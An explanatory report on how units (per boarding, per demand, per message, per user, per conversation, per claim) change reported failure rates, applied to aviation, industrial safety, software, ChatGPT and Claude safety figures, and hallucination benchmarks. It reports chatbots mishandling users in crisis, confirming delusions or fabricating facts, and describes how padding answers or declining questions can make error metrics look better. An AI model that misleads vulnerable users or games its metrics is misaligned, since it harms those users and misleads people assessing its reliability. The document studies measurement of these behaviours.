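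Either way, the traveler doesn't need to know the length of the flight, and a trip with one connection is about twice as risky as a nonstop trip. Comparing flying with driving does require a driving distance, because the risk of driving is measured per mile. At the American rate of 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles, one boarding is about as risky as driving 7 miles, whether the flight covers 300 miles or 3,000.

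Deaths are so rare that counting minor incidents would give a larger sample, but Barnett and Wang found no support for using more common events as a proxy for death risk. Among major American airlines between January 1990 and March 1996, those with more incidents per departure had slightly lower death risks, with a correlation of −0.10. For serious nonfatal accidents, the correlation was −0.34. The negative signs may be due to chance, because there were so few airlines and deaths.

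### Failures per demand and failures per hour

IEC 61508 is an international standard for electronic systems that keep machinery and industrial plants safe. A typical safety function opens a valve when the pressure in a tank gets too high. A demand is an occasion when the function has to act. A function is "low-demand" if demands come no more than once a year and "high-demand" if they come more often. It is "continuous" if it always runs during normal operation, as railway signaling does.

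For low-demand functions, engineers estimate the average probability of failure on demand. For high-demand and continuous functions, they estimate the frequency of dangerous failures per hour. A low-demand function may sit idle for years (Intertek, 2026), and a fault can stay hidden all that time. Lundteigen and Rausand note in *Demand Modes and Performance Measures for Reliability* that the fault isn't hazardous until a demand comes. Hours without a demand therefore don't count as exposure to an explosion, even if a safety valve is rusting during them. When a function is in constant use, a fault can cause an accident right away, so engineers want to know how often the function fails.

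The standard has four safety integrity levels, with 4 the strictest. Level 2 requires a probability of failure on demand of at least 0.001 but less than 0.01, or between 0.1 and 1 dangerous failures per million hours. Converting from one measure to the other requires the demand rate:

dangerous events per year = demands per year × probability of failure on demand

A function with a 0.005 probability of failure and one demand a year leads to 0.005 dangerous events a year. Since a year has 8,760 hours, that is 0.57 per million hours, which is also in the level 2 band. With one demand every ten years, the same function leads to 0.057 per million hours, which is in the level 3 band. The two sets of bands match only when demands occur about once every 10,000 hours, or a little more than a year.

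More frequent demands can also change the level a function has to meet. *Whitepaper on the topic of how to manage safety instrumented functions (SIFs)* (Lundteigen, Håbrekke and Lee, 2025) uses the example of a valve that must open to release gas for burning. A mechanical backup opens if the valve does not, and the plant can tolerate 0.01 failures of the valve function a year.

| Demands per year | Highest tolerable probability of failure on demand | Level required |
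|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.005 | 2 |
| 5 | 0.002 | 2 |
| 10 | 0.001 | 2 |
| 20 | 0.0005 | 3 |

The limit of 0.01 failures a year is the same in every row. It equals about 1.1 failures per million hours, which falls in the band for level 1. The same valve function could therefore need level 1, 2 or 3, depending on the unit and the demand rate.

The unit also affects how engineers maintain the valve. In the example, its parts develop 4.1 hidden dangerous faults per million hours. Testing more often lowers the probability of failure on demand, because a test may find a fault before the next demand does. The valve needs a test every 2,439 hours if it faces two demands a year, and every 244 hours, or 36 times a year, if it faces 20. Lundteigen and colleagues consider such frequent testing unrealistic and likely to wear out the equipment. The hourly formula doesn't include the time between tests, so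 it gives 4.1 failures per million hours, well above the limit of 1.1, however often anyone tests the valve.

Engineers haven't settled which measure to use for high-demand functions. IEC 61511, the related standard for process plants such as refineries, allows both measures and gives no guidance on choosing between them. Lundteigen and Rausand also question setting the border between low and high demand at one demand a year, since the low-demand measure can work for some functions above it.

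A chatbot's refusal of dangerous requests resembles a low-demand function, because most conversations contain no such request. Suppose a model wrongly complies with 1% of dangerous requests. It will fail once per million conversations if one conversation in 10,000 contains such a request, and 100 times per million if one in 100 does. A company that moves the model to a product with different users can keep using the 1% figure if the requests are similarly difficult, but it has to measure the demand rate again.

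### Natural units for software

In StickyMinds' *More Reliable Software Faster and Cheaper*, John Musa, one of the creators of software reliability engineering, defines a natural unit as a unit other than time that is related to how much processing the software does. Transactions, telephone calls, pages of output and queries are examples. The failure rate is then the number of failures per call or per page.

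Musa uses natural units mainly because they relate directly to what customers care about. Suppose a phone system fails once in every 10,000 calls. An office that handles 1,000 calls a day will have a failure about every ten days, while an office that handles ten a day will wait nearly three years. Measured per day, the same software looks a hundred times less reliable in the busy office. The rate per call is the same in both, and each office can multiply it by its own number of calls to estimate how many failures to expect.

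A shared unit also lets engineers add up failures from different parts of a system. *An Introduction to Software Reliability Engineering* (Musa and Williams, 2014) gives the example of a call-forwarding service with a limit of 200 failures per million calls. The telephone network accounts for 95, the operating system for 4 and the hardware for 1, which leaves 100 for the new software. This subtraction wouldn't work if hardware failures were counted per hour and network failures per call.

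The failure rate per call also depends on the mix of calls. In Musa's version of the example, 17% of test cases are fax calls, in line with how customers use the service. If fax calls failed 400 times per million and all others 40 times, the overall rate would be about 101 per million. For a customer whose calls were half fax, it would be 220. Musa therefore recommends listing the operations a product performs and how often each occurs, and testing them in those proportions.

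Musa allowed either kind of unit, time included, as long as the same one applied throughout. One practical reason to use time is that it's easy to record. Dwyer argues that software fails per execution, not per hour, but that executions are hard to track, so testers usually use test time instead. Dwyer would count only unique executions, reasoning that a process that has run successfully once won't fail later. That reasoning doesn't apply to language models, which usually choose their words partly at random and can answer the same prompt safely once and dangerously the next time.

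### The search for a constant rate

Most of these choices follow a common rule. In *Guidelines for Statistical Testing*, a manual for suppliers of the European Space Agency, Strigini and Littlewood (1997) recommend looking for a unit in which the failure rate is roughly constant. If a procedure's longer runs are no more likely to fail than its shorter ones, they recommend counting runs. Programs can fail only while they are running, so processor time is usually better than calendar time, but it too needs adjusting when a program moves to a faster machine.

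The same check works for a language model. The turn is a good unit if conversations of 20 turns contain about twice as many events as conversations of 10 turns, but the conversation is better if both contain about the same number. The medical conversations in *TAF-MED* fit neither pattern neatly, because later turns were riskier than the first. A similar check for agent-hours would compare long and short stretches of work.

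Units may not be independent even when the average rate is constant. In a flight control system, each set of sensor readings closely resembles the one before, so Strigini and Littlewood would often treat a long stretch of readings as a single test case. For a chatbot, this is a reason to sample whole conversations, even when the published rate is per turn.

No unit gives a constant rate when the software keeps changing. Musa recorded the processor time between failures of a program at Bell Labs while programmers fixed each fault they found. Strigini and Littlewood report that the estimated average time to the next failure rose from 289 seconds after 40 failures to 1,054 seconds after 130. A single rate for the whole period would not have been accurate for either the early or the late version. A company that updates its model every few weeks has the same reason to report a separate rate for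 each version.

People disagree about how to weigh a rate's constancy against its usefulness to the reader. The Shape of Code's *The units of measurement for software reliability* (2024) starts with who will use the measurement. Managers may want the expected cost of failures, while someone using a word processor may want failures per document. The failure rate per document will vary if some documents are much longer than others, but a writer knows how many documents they have to produce and probably doesn't know how much processor time each will take. A rate per document is still usable if it is reported with the typical length of the documents.

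Some systems need more than one unit. Strigini and Littlewood give the example of nuclear reactor systems that both control the reactor and protect it in an emergency. The control function runs continuously, so it needs a failure rate per hour, while the protection function needs a probability of failure on demand. Averaging the two would hide a protection function that is almost never needed but usually fails when it is.

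## ChatGPT mental health figures: users and messages

How often a chatbot fails people in crisis depends on how often they turn to it and how well it answers them. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimates how often people in crisis turn to ChatGPT, both as the share of users active in a given week who show possible signs of serious distress and as the share of messages that contain such signs.

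| Possible signs of | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

Suicidal intent and emotional attachment are equally common among users, but suicidal intent is two thirds more common in messages. Part of that difference may come from the definitions. The user figure for suicide covers explicit indicators of potential planning or intent, while the message figure covers explicit or implicit indicators of suicidal thoughts or intent. Someone who hints at such thoughts without mentioning a plan could add to the message figure but not the user figure.

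### From percentages to people and messages

ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users in October 2025, according to an announcement by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, reported in ABC7 Bay Area's *Over 1 million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide weekly* (2025). The nearest figure for messages is from July 2025, when 700 million users sent 18 billion messages a week, according to *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), as quoted in National Review. Dividing July's messages by October's users gives 22.5 messages per user per week.

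| Possible signs of | Users per week | Messages per week | Messages per affected user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 560,000 | 1.8 million | 3.2 |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 1.2 million | 9 million | 7.5 |
| Heightened emotional attachment | 1.2 million | 5.4 million | 4.5 |

The last column depends on the average number of messages per user but not on the number of users. July's figures alone give 25.7 messages per user, which would raise the 3.2 to 3.7. Rounding matters more, because a published 0.01% could be anything from 0.005% to 0.015%, so the number of messages per affected user could be between 1.5 and 5.2. The 7.5 for suicide is less meaningful than the other two because it divides a broad category of messages by a narrow category of users.

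OpenAI also doesn't specify whether its percentages cover ChatGPT's replies as well as users' messages. The 18 billion total includes only users' messages. With replies included, the total is roughly 36 billion, and 0.01% of it is 3.6 million messages, or 6.4 per affected user.

### Why the two figures don't convert

If a user sent 22.5 messages a week, and each independently had a 0.01% chance of showing signs of psychosis or mania, the user would have about a 0.22% chance of sending at least one such message that week, three times the published 0.07%. The same calculation gives 0.67% for emotional attachment, against a published 0.15%. It gives 1.12% for suicide, but comparing that with the published figure is less reliable because the definitions differ.

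The reason is that these messages cluster within users. If they were independent, hardly anyone would send two in the same week, so the 1.8 million messages would come from almost 1.8 million people. OpenAI's figures put the number of people at 560,000. Clustering is what one would expect of an illness, since someone who believes that aircraft are stealing their thoughts is unlikely to mention it only once. The two percentages can't show whether a typical affected user sends three such messages in one conversation or one on each of three days.

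The 0.22% is only a rough benchmark, because users don't all send 22.5 messages a week. Suppose a tenth of users send 180 and the rest send 5, which gives the same average. If every message still carried the same independent risk, the heavy users would make up 80% of the people affected, but the share of all users affected would fall only from 0.225% to 0.223%. Unequal use alone could bring it down to 0.07% only if a tiny group of people sent nearly all of ChatGPT's messages. Most of the gap must therefore come from differences in risk between users or in how OpenAI measured the two rates.

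Unequal use has a larger effect on how to interpret the 3.2 messages. About one in seven of affected users' messages shows signs of psychosis or mania if they send 22.5 messages a week, but only about one in 56 does if they send 180.

Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, also found direct evidence that emotional use is concentrated among a few people. They ran automated classifiers over more than 3 million conversations, looking for cues such as loneliness, dependence and affectionate language. They compared randomly chosen users of ChatGPT's Advanced Voice Mode with "power users", who had been among its 1,000 heaviest users on at least one day. The classifiers found more of these cues in the power users' conversations, and a small number of users accounted for a disproportionate share of the most emotional conversations.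 Heavy users may therefore send more messages and also show more emotional cues per message. The concentration may differ for ChatGPT as a whole, because most of the classifiers flagged voice conversations 3 to 10 times as often as text ones.

### A week, a month and a year

The rate per message isn't tied to a period of time. If 0.01% of messages show signs of psychosis or mania every week, then 0.01% do over a year. The rate per user can be higher over a year than over a week, and how much higher depends on how often the same people are affected again.

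The table below compares three possibilities, assuming a fixed group of users who are active every week. In the middle column, each person's signs last four weeks and don't return that year, so a quarter of the affected users are new each week.

| Period | Same people every week | Four-week episodes | Independent each week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 0.07% | 0.07% | 0.07% |
| 4 weeks | 0.07% | 0.12% | 0.28% |
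| 52 weeks | 0.07% | 0.96% | 3.6% |

For 800 million users, the bottom row ranges from 560,000 to about 29 million people. The corresponding range for suicidal planning or intent is 1.2 million to 60 million.

In practice, more people use ChatGPT at some point in a year than in any one week, and the denominator of a yearly rate should include all of them. The percentage of users affected can therefore fall as the period gets longer, even though the number affected can't. If 1.2 billion people used ChatGPT over the year and the same 560,000 were affected throughout, the yearly rate would be 0.047%, lower than the weekly rate.

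Changes in how much people use ChatGPT also affect the two units differently. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that people send 50% more messages a day six months after signing up than they did at first. Suppose all users sent 50% more messages and the rate per message stayed at 0.01%. The weekly share of users affected would rise from 0.07% to about 0.105% if the additional messages showing signs came from people who hadn't shown any before, at 3.2 such messages each. It would stay at 0.07% if they came from people already affected.

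### Signs of distress and poor responses

These percentages describe what users write, not how often ChatGPT does something wrong. A message about suicide counts the same whether the reply is excellent or dangerous. In safety engineering terms, the percentages estimate the demand rate. Calculating a rate of misbehavior also requires the share of those demands that ChatGPT handles badly.

OpenAI estimated that an update to GPT-5, the model behind ChatGPT, had reduced responses that fell short of its guidelines by 65% to 80% in recent real use, compared with the version released on August 15. It didn't publish the failure rate before or after the update. If ChatGPT had been mishandling 30% of the 1.8 million weekly messages with signs of psychosis or mania, a 65% reduction would leave 189,000 poor responses a week. If it had been mishandling 3%, 18,900 would remain. Both results assume that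 the reduction applies to all such messages, but OpenAI's figure is for "challenging" conversations about mental health.

OpenAI did publish failure rates for sets of more than 1,000 difficult test conversations in each area.

| Area | Reduction in real use | Test failures, previous GPT-5 | Test failures, updated GPT-5 | Reduction on the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mental health | 65% | 73% | 8% | 89% |
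| Suicide and self-harm | 65% | 23% | 9% | 61% |
| Emotional reliance | about 80% | 50% | 3% | 94% |

The test failures can't fill in the missing base rates. OpenAI chose the test conversations because they were likely to produce bad answers, and it warns that the error rates don't represent average use. In two of the three areas, failures also fell much more on the test than in real use. For mental health, they fell to about a ninth of their previous level on the test and to about a third in real use.

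Clinicians found smaller improvements, but they compared the updated model with GPT-4o, an older model. They counted 39% fewer undesired responses for mental health, 52% fewer for suicide and self-harm, and 42% fewer for emotional reliance. They agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time about whether a response was acceptable, so a count of poor responses would depend noticeably on who graded them.

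### Rare signals and large headlines

OpenAI warned that its estimates might "change materially" as its definitions and methods developed. Because the signs are rare, small differences in measurement can greatly change the reported rate. OpenAI compared the problem to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

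Suppose 100 of every million messages show signs of psychosis or mania, and a classifier finds 90 of them but also wrongly flags one in every 5,000 ordinary messages, or about 200. The reported rate is then 0.029%, almost three times the true rate, and fewer than a third of the flagged messages are real cases. If engineers halve the number of false alarms, the reported rate falls by about a third even though users' messages haven't changed. A stricter classifier would also miss more real cases, and OpenAI says it has to accept some false positives to avoid missing too many.

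False alarms can also affect the two counts differently. Random mistakes would mostly involve different people, so they would raise the user count proportionally more than the message count and make real cases look less clustered. Repeatedly misclassifying one person's long work of fiction could add dozens of messages but only one user.

News outlets mostly converted the user percentages into numbers of people. Dawn's *Over a million people every week show ‘suicidal intent’ on ChatGPT* (2025) multiplied 0.15% by 800 million to get about 1.2 million people, and gave slightly fewer than 600,000 for psychosis or mania. The arithmetic is right, but a number of people sounds more certain than a percentage that OpenAI described as an initial estimate. ABC7 Bay Area went further, describing the 1.2 million as people whose conversations indicate that they are considering taking their own lives. OpenAI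 had written of indicators of "potential" planning or intent, and some of the people its classifiers flagged may have had no such thoughts.

Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* reported that "millions of people" a week send messages suggesting emotional dependence or plans for self-harm. Each category contains about 1.2 million people, but OpenAI notes that some users appear in more than one, so the combined total is between 1.2 million and 2.4 million. It reaches 2 million only if no more than 400,000 people are in both.

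ABC7 Bay Area also reported that ChatGPT's referral to crisis helplines "doesn't happen 9% of the time". The figure appears to come from the updated model's 91% score on the suicide and self-harm test. That test used deliberately difficult conversations and graded several kinds of behavior, so a failure didn't necessarily mean a missing referral. Multiplying the 9% by 1.2 million people would give 108,000 people a week without a referral, a number OpenAI's data don't support.

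### Anthropic's count of conversations

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study of Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, used the conversation as its unit. It looked for "disempowerment potential", meaning that a conversation could lead someone to hold false beliefs, make value judgments that aren't really their own, or act against their values. The study randomly sampled 1,499,397 conversations from December 12 to 19, 2025. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, removed conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical work, and those in which the user had malicious intent. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, rated the remaining 110,233 for severity and for "amplifying factors", such as a user's vulnerability or attachment to the chatbot, which may make disempowerment more likely.

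Anthropic gives the severe rates as 1 in N conversations. The last column below comes from the numbers of conversations that Sharma and colleagues analyzed further.

| What the model rated | Severe | Moderate or severe |
|---|---|---|
| Potential to distort beliefs about reality | 1 in 1,300 (0.076%) | 0.48% |
| Potential to distort value judgments | 1 in 2,100 (0.05%) | 0.53% |
| Potential to distort actions | 1 in 6,000 (0.02%) | 0.88% |
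| User's vulnerability | about 1 in 300 (0.3%) | 2.1% |
| User's attachment to the chatbot | 1 in 1,200 (0.08%) | 0.28% |

Distorted beliefs are the most common severe problem, but the order of the first three rows reverses when moderate cases are included, making distorted actions the most common problem overall. In a severe case of distorted beliefs, Claude might confirm a user's delusion about a government plot. In a severe case of distorted actions, the user hands over many decisions in different parts of life, which is much more than regularly asking what to do.

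All of these rates use the full 1.5 million conversations as the denominator, and about 40% of those involve software development. Among the 110,233 conversations that passed the first filter, the rate of severe reality distortion is about 1%, nearly 14 times the rate across all conversations. Rates also vary by subject. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those about software. If more programmers used Claude, its overall rate would fall, much as Waymo's would probably fall if it drove more freeway miles.

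The study comes closer than OpenAI's percentages to measuring what the model did, since a severe rating for reality distortion requires Claude to confirm a delusion or make something up. The ratings still measure potential harm, but Sharma and colleagues also searched for "actualized" cases, in which a user adopted a false belief or regretted sending a message that Claude had drafted. They found signs of adopted false beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and of regretted messages in 0.018%. These rates equal about one in ten of the conversations with moderate or severe potential for distorted beliefs, and one in fifty of those with moderate or severe potential for distorted actions. Both are probably underestimates, because a person who regrets a message may never return to the conversation to mention it.

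Counting conversations also gives one with 200 exchanges the same weight as one with five. Many of the severe cases of reality distortion lasted for dozens of exchanges, and most of the patterns grew worse as the conversation went on. Phang and colleagues point out that flagging a conversation whenever any message triggers a classifier can produce more false positives in long conversations. If a classifier wrongly flagged 0.1% of messages independently, it would flag 0.5% of harmless five-message conversations and 9.5% of harmless 100-message conversations. Claude Opus 4.5 rated each conversation as a whole, so this calculation doesn't apply to its ratings, but long conversations are still harder to judge than short ones.

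Mistakes in rating borderline cases can considerably change the rate of a rare category. In 350 ratings of 50 conversations, Claude Opus 4.5 gave the same severity rating as a person 74% of the time and came within one level 96% of the time. About 1,140 conversations were rated severe for reality distortion and about 6,060 moderate. If 5% of moderate cases were mistakenly rated severe, roughly 300 of the 1,140 would be errors. The study's published margins of error are too narrow because they cover only sampling error, not rating mistakes. Sharma and colleagues caution against treating the rates as precise.

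The researchers also found that disempowerment potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025, but they used a different denominator. Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited time, so they analyzed more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down. One possible explanation they give is that people had fewer basic failures to complain about as Claude improved. Suppose 1,000 rated conversations include 20 with disempowerment potential and 200 complaints about basic failures. If half of those complaints disappear, the rate rises from 2% to 2.2%, although there are still only 20 conversations with disempowerment potential.

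### Comparing ChatGPT with Claude

The two companies' figures are similar in size but count different things. OpenAI found possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07% of weekly users, or 560,000 people. Sharma and colleagues found severe reality distortion potential, meaning that a chatbot may have misled someone, in 0.076% of conversations. They calculated that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have 76,000 such cases daily, which comes to 532,000 a week. A person with psychosis whom ChatGPT answers well would appear in OpenAI's count, while a conversation in which Claude misleads a healthy person with fabricated information could appear in the count by Sharma and colleagues.

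Emotional attachment is a better subject for comparison, because both companies rated the user's relationship with the chatbot. OpenAI found heightened attachment in 0.15% of weekly users, and Anthropic found severe attachment in 0.083% of conversations. To convert Anthropic's rate to users, one needs the average number of conversations per user and the number of attached conversations per affected user:

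share of users affected = share of conversations affected × conversations per user ÷ affected conversations per affected user

Suppose Claude's users average five conversations a week. If each attached user has one conversation that shows attachment, 0.42% of users are attached, nearly three times OpenAI's figure. If each has five such conversations, the share is 0.083%, about half of OpenAI's figure. If attached users are heavy users with 20 such conversations each, the share is 0.021%. The published data aren't enough to tell which chatbot has the larger share of attached users, even if the two definitions of attachment are equivalent.

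Anthropic could replace these assumptions with a count of the accounts behind the affected conversations. Sharma and colleagues examined each conversation separately because of privacy restrictions, though Anthropic says studying users could help it recognize sustained patterns. OpenAI could instead publish a rate per conversation. Either company would also need to state its rule for when a conversation ends.

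Even with matching units, the rates wouldn't be comparable if the classifiers differed. Sharma and colleagues have published their prompts and rating scales for other companies to use. With the same rater, OpenAI and Anthropic could each test a random sample from the same week and report results by subject, which would keep Claude's many programming conversations from lowering its overall rate. They would also need people to check a sample of the ratings for both products, because a Claude model might rate Claude's writing style differently from ChatGPT's.

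A count of conversations would still miss some risks. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes cases in which one conversation contains subtle signs of harmful intent and a later one contains a request that seems harmless by itself. Raters might find no event if they judged each conversation separately, but could find one if they judged both together as part of one user's week. ChatGPT now carries short safety notes from one conversation to the next for a limited time, so a test that presents each conversation on its own would also omit information the model has in real use.

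## Factual errors: per claim, per response and per question

A chatbot that answers a question about Marie Curie with a single date can get only one fact wrong, while one that answers with a biography can get dozens wrong. An error rate per turn counts both answers as equal exposure. A rate per token accounts for their length, but many tokens state no fact. Researchers who study factual errors, or "hallucinations", therefore often count claims as well as whole responses.

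### Two ways to score an answer

To get a rate per claim, a grader splits each response into separate factual claims, checks each one, and divides the number of wrong claims by the total. To get a rate per response, the grader decides whether each response contains at least one error, often counting only major errors, and divides the number of responses with an error by the total number of responses.

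Both methods require judgment. "Curie was born in Warsaw in 1857" has the right city and the wrong year, so it could count as one wrong claim, or as one right claim and one wrong one. Scoring whole responses avoids that problem, but someone still has to decide whether a wrong birth year is a major error.

The formula for turning a rate into a chance connects the two methods. If 2% of claims are wrong and errors are independent, the chance of an error depends heavily on length:

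| Claims in the response | Expected wrong claims | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 2% |
| 10 | 0.2 | 18% |
| 30 | 0.6 | 45% |
| 100 | 2 | 87% |

In practice, errors often cluster. A model that confuses two people with the same name may get the birthplace, the profession and the year of death all wrong. If the 30 claims came in ten groups of three, and each group was either all right or all wrong, the chance of at least one error would be 18% instead of 45%. The expected number of wrong claims would still be 0.6.

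### GPT-5 in both units

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card*, a description of the model and its tests published in August 2025, reports both rates. It distinguishes a fast model, which answers most questions, from a reasoning model for harder ones. OpenAI tested both models and two older ones, o3 and GPT-4o, on real ChatGPT traffic with web browsing turned on. The last column below is calculated from the second and fourth.

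| Model | Wrong claims | Responses with a major error | Correct claims per response | Wrong claims per response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, reasoning | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 | 0.34 |
| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 | 1.12 |
| GPT-5, fast | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 | 0.63 |
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 | 1.01 |

GPT-4o is slightly worse than o3 per claim but slightly better per response. Length probably explains part of the reversal, since o3 made about 8.8 claims per response and GPT-4o about 7.8. Both gaps are small enough that they could also be due to chance.

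If errors were independent and every response had the average length, about 48% of the fast GPT-5 model's responses would contain a wrong claim. OpenAI found major errors in only 11.6% of responses. Part of the gap comes from responses with only minor errors, and part comes from errors clustering in the same responses, but we can't tell from these averages how much each contributes.

The improvement from GPT-4o to the fast GPT-5 model also depends on the unit. The share of claims that were wrong fell by 26%, the number of wrong claims per response by 38%, and the share of responses with a major error by 44%. Shorter answers contributed to the drop in wrong claims per response and probably to the drop in responses with a major error. They also contained 13% fewer correct claims per response. The Algorithmic Bridge's *GPT-5 Is Here* mixed the units. It described a 26% reduction but illustrated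 it with the shares of responses with a major error, 11.6% and 20.6%, which differ by 44%.

OpenAI later published both rates for GPT-5.2, again with its earlier reasoning models for comparison. Aigazine's *GPT-5.2 slashes hallucinations* gives these figures:

| Reasoning model | Wrong claims | Responses with a major error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.1% | 7.3% |
| GPT-5.1 | 1.5% | 8.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.8% | 5.8% |

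GPT-5 looks four times better per claim but about 50% worse per response in the later card than in its own system card. The most likely reason is that the test changed. In the first test, there were about seven wrong claims for every response with a major error. At the same ratio, GPT-5's responses in the second test would have needed about 47 claims each, over six times as many as before. Either the answers were much longer, or OpenAI changed how it split claims or what it considered a major error. The rates in the two cards therefore aren't comparable, even though they have the same names.

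Aigazine describes the improvement in GPT-5.2 as roughly 30% to 40%. The improvement over GPT-5.1 is 47% per claim and 34% per response, but over GPT-5 it is only 27% per claim and 21% per response.

Conversions like these require details that companies don't always provide. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy told Fortune (2026) that the system card for GPT-6 Astra, a more recent OpenAI model, doesn't always properly explain how the company ran its evaluations.

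### Padding and brevity

Padding an answer lowers its error rate per token, and can also lower the rate per claim if the added facts are hard to get wrong. Suppose a model makes five claims per answer and 4% of them are wrong, which averages 0.2 wrong claims per answer. If it adds 15 correct claims to each answer, such as that Paris is in France, the rate per claim falls to 1%, but readers still get 0.2 wrong claims per answer.

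A rate per response has the opposite bias. If one model makes five claims per response with 4% wrong, and another makes 20 with 2% wrong, their chances of making at least one error in a response are 18% and 33%. The terse model looks safer although it is wrong twice as often per claim. Someone who needed 20 facts would have to ask it four questions, and the chance of at least one error in the four responses would be 56%.

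Very low rates per claim can also sound more reassuring than they should. Weights & Biases' *GPT-5 Benchmark Scores* reports hallucination rates of 0.7% and 0.8% for GPT-5 on the two parts of LongFact, a benchmark that asks for long factual answers and checks each claim. At 0.7%, an answer with 50 claims has about a 30% chance of containing at least one error if errors are independent.

The rate per claim is useful to someone who checks and uses facts one at a time. The rate per response is more useful for a document that a single error can ruin. Harvey LAB-AA, a test of AI agents on legal work, uses a strict version of response-level scoring. According to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, work that meets every other requirement gets no credit if it contains one material hallucination. If a legal memo made 300 claims and each had an independent 0.1% chance of containing such an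 error, 26% of memos would fail. A shorter memo would be more likely to pass, but the other requirements limit how much an agent can leave out.

### Questions a model declines

A model can also avoid an error by declining to answer. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* compares two small models on SimpleQA, a benchmark of short factual questions. The older one, o4-mini, answered 24% of the questions correctly and 75% incorrectly, and declined 1%. GPT-5's small reasoning model answered 22% correctly and 26% incorrectly, and declined 52%. The older model answered slightly more questions correctly but gave nearly three times as many wrong answers.

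OpenAI's percentages use every question as the denominator. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, uses a narrower one for the "hallucination rate" on its AA-Omniscience benchmark. The first version, which Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe, had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software. Models have no search tools, and their instructions are to answer only if they are confident. Another model then grades each answer as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. The rate is

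hallucination rate = incorrect ÷ (incorrect + partially correct + not attempted)

The denominator is every question the model didn't answer correctly, so two models that take the same test have different denominators. A model that knows more is judged on fewer questions, and this can reverse a ranking. Here are two invented models, each asked 100 questions:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 70 | 40 |
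| Wrong | 18 | 20 |
| Declined | 12 | 40 |
| Wrong, per question asked | 18% | 20% |
| Wrong, per answer given | 20% | 33% |
| Wrong, per question not answered correctly | 60% | 33% |

Model A has nearly twice the hallucination rate of Model B but gives fewer wrong answers.

Published results show a similar reversal. On the first version of the benchmark, Claude 4.5 Haiku had 16% accuracy and a 26% hallucination rate, so it gave about 22 wrong answers per 100 questions. GPT-6 Astra had 63% accuracy and a 51% hallucination rate, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026). Its hallucination rate was almost twice that of Claude 4.5 Haiku, but it gave about 19 wrong answers per 100 questions.

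Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gives late October results for two Google models on version 1.1 of the benchmark. Gemini 4 Argon had 48% accuracy and a 4% hallucination rate, which works out to about 2 wrong answers per 100 questions. Gemini 4 Carbon had 58% accuracy and an 11% hallucination rate, or about 5 wrong answers per 100.

Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had a hallucination rate of 59% in November and ranked second in accuracy, behind Claude Fable 5.2. If its accuracy was 68%, the highest on the benchmark before these two models appeared, it gave about 19 wrong answers per 100 questions. That is about nine times as many as Argon gave, although Astra's hallucination rate was almost 15 times Argon's. Argon did better by either measure, because its 4% hallucination rate limits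 it to at most 4 wrong answers per 100 questions, whatever its accuracy.

### Why the company divides this way

Jackson and colleagues argue that most benchmarks encourage guessing, because a guess might be right while declining to answer never earns a point. They intend the hallucination rate to show how likely a model is to give a wrong answer when it doesn't know the right one. This is an attempt to measure at-risk exposure, since a model that knows an answer is unlikely to invent one.

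Easy questions don't affect this denominator, so a company couldn't make a model look more honest by adding them to the test. If Model A's test included another 100 questions that the model answered correctly, its errors per question asked would fall from 18% to 9%, but its hallucination rate would still be 60%.

A Hacker News commenter, aesthesia, objected that the rate isn't the chance of encountering a hallucination in everyday use, because people ask a model things it knows too. That chance also depends on how often the model doesn't know the answer and on how closely the test questions resemble the ones people ask. For everyday use, wrong answers per question asked is the more relevant measure, but it too has to be calculated from questions like the user's own.

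The name "hallucination rate" makes the denominator easy to mistake. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* defines the rate as incorrect answers divided by total answers, but the correct denominator is the number of questions the model didn't get right. The source reports 54% accuracy and an 88% hallucination rate for Gemini 3 Pro Preview, which would add up to 142% if they shared a denominator. The model gave wrong answers to 88% of the 46% of questions it didn't get right, or about 40 of every 100 questions.

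Even with the correct denominator, the rate doesn't exactly measure how often a model guesses. Suppose a model doesn't know the answers to 60 of 100 questions, guesses on 30 of them and gets 10 right. It guessed on half the questions it didn't know, but its hallucination rate is 20 out of 50, or 40%, because the 10 lucky guesses count as correct answers. Vague answers can lower the rate too. When the correct answer is 24.8, an answer of 25 counts as partially correct, so it adds to the denominator but not to the number of wrong answers.

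A model can also get a very low rate by declining almost every question, so an accuracy figure should accompany the rate. Artificial Analysis also publishes a net score, the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of incorrect ones. Model A would score 52 and Model B 20. A model that declined every question would score zero, which would have placed it fourth among the 36 models in the 2025 study. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, though none of those models attempted fewer than 42% of the questions.

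Accuracy and the hallucination rate together give the number of wrong answers per question asked:

wrong answers per question = (1 − accuracy) × hallucination rate

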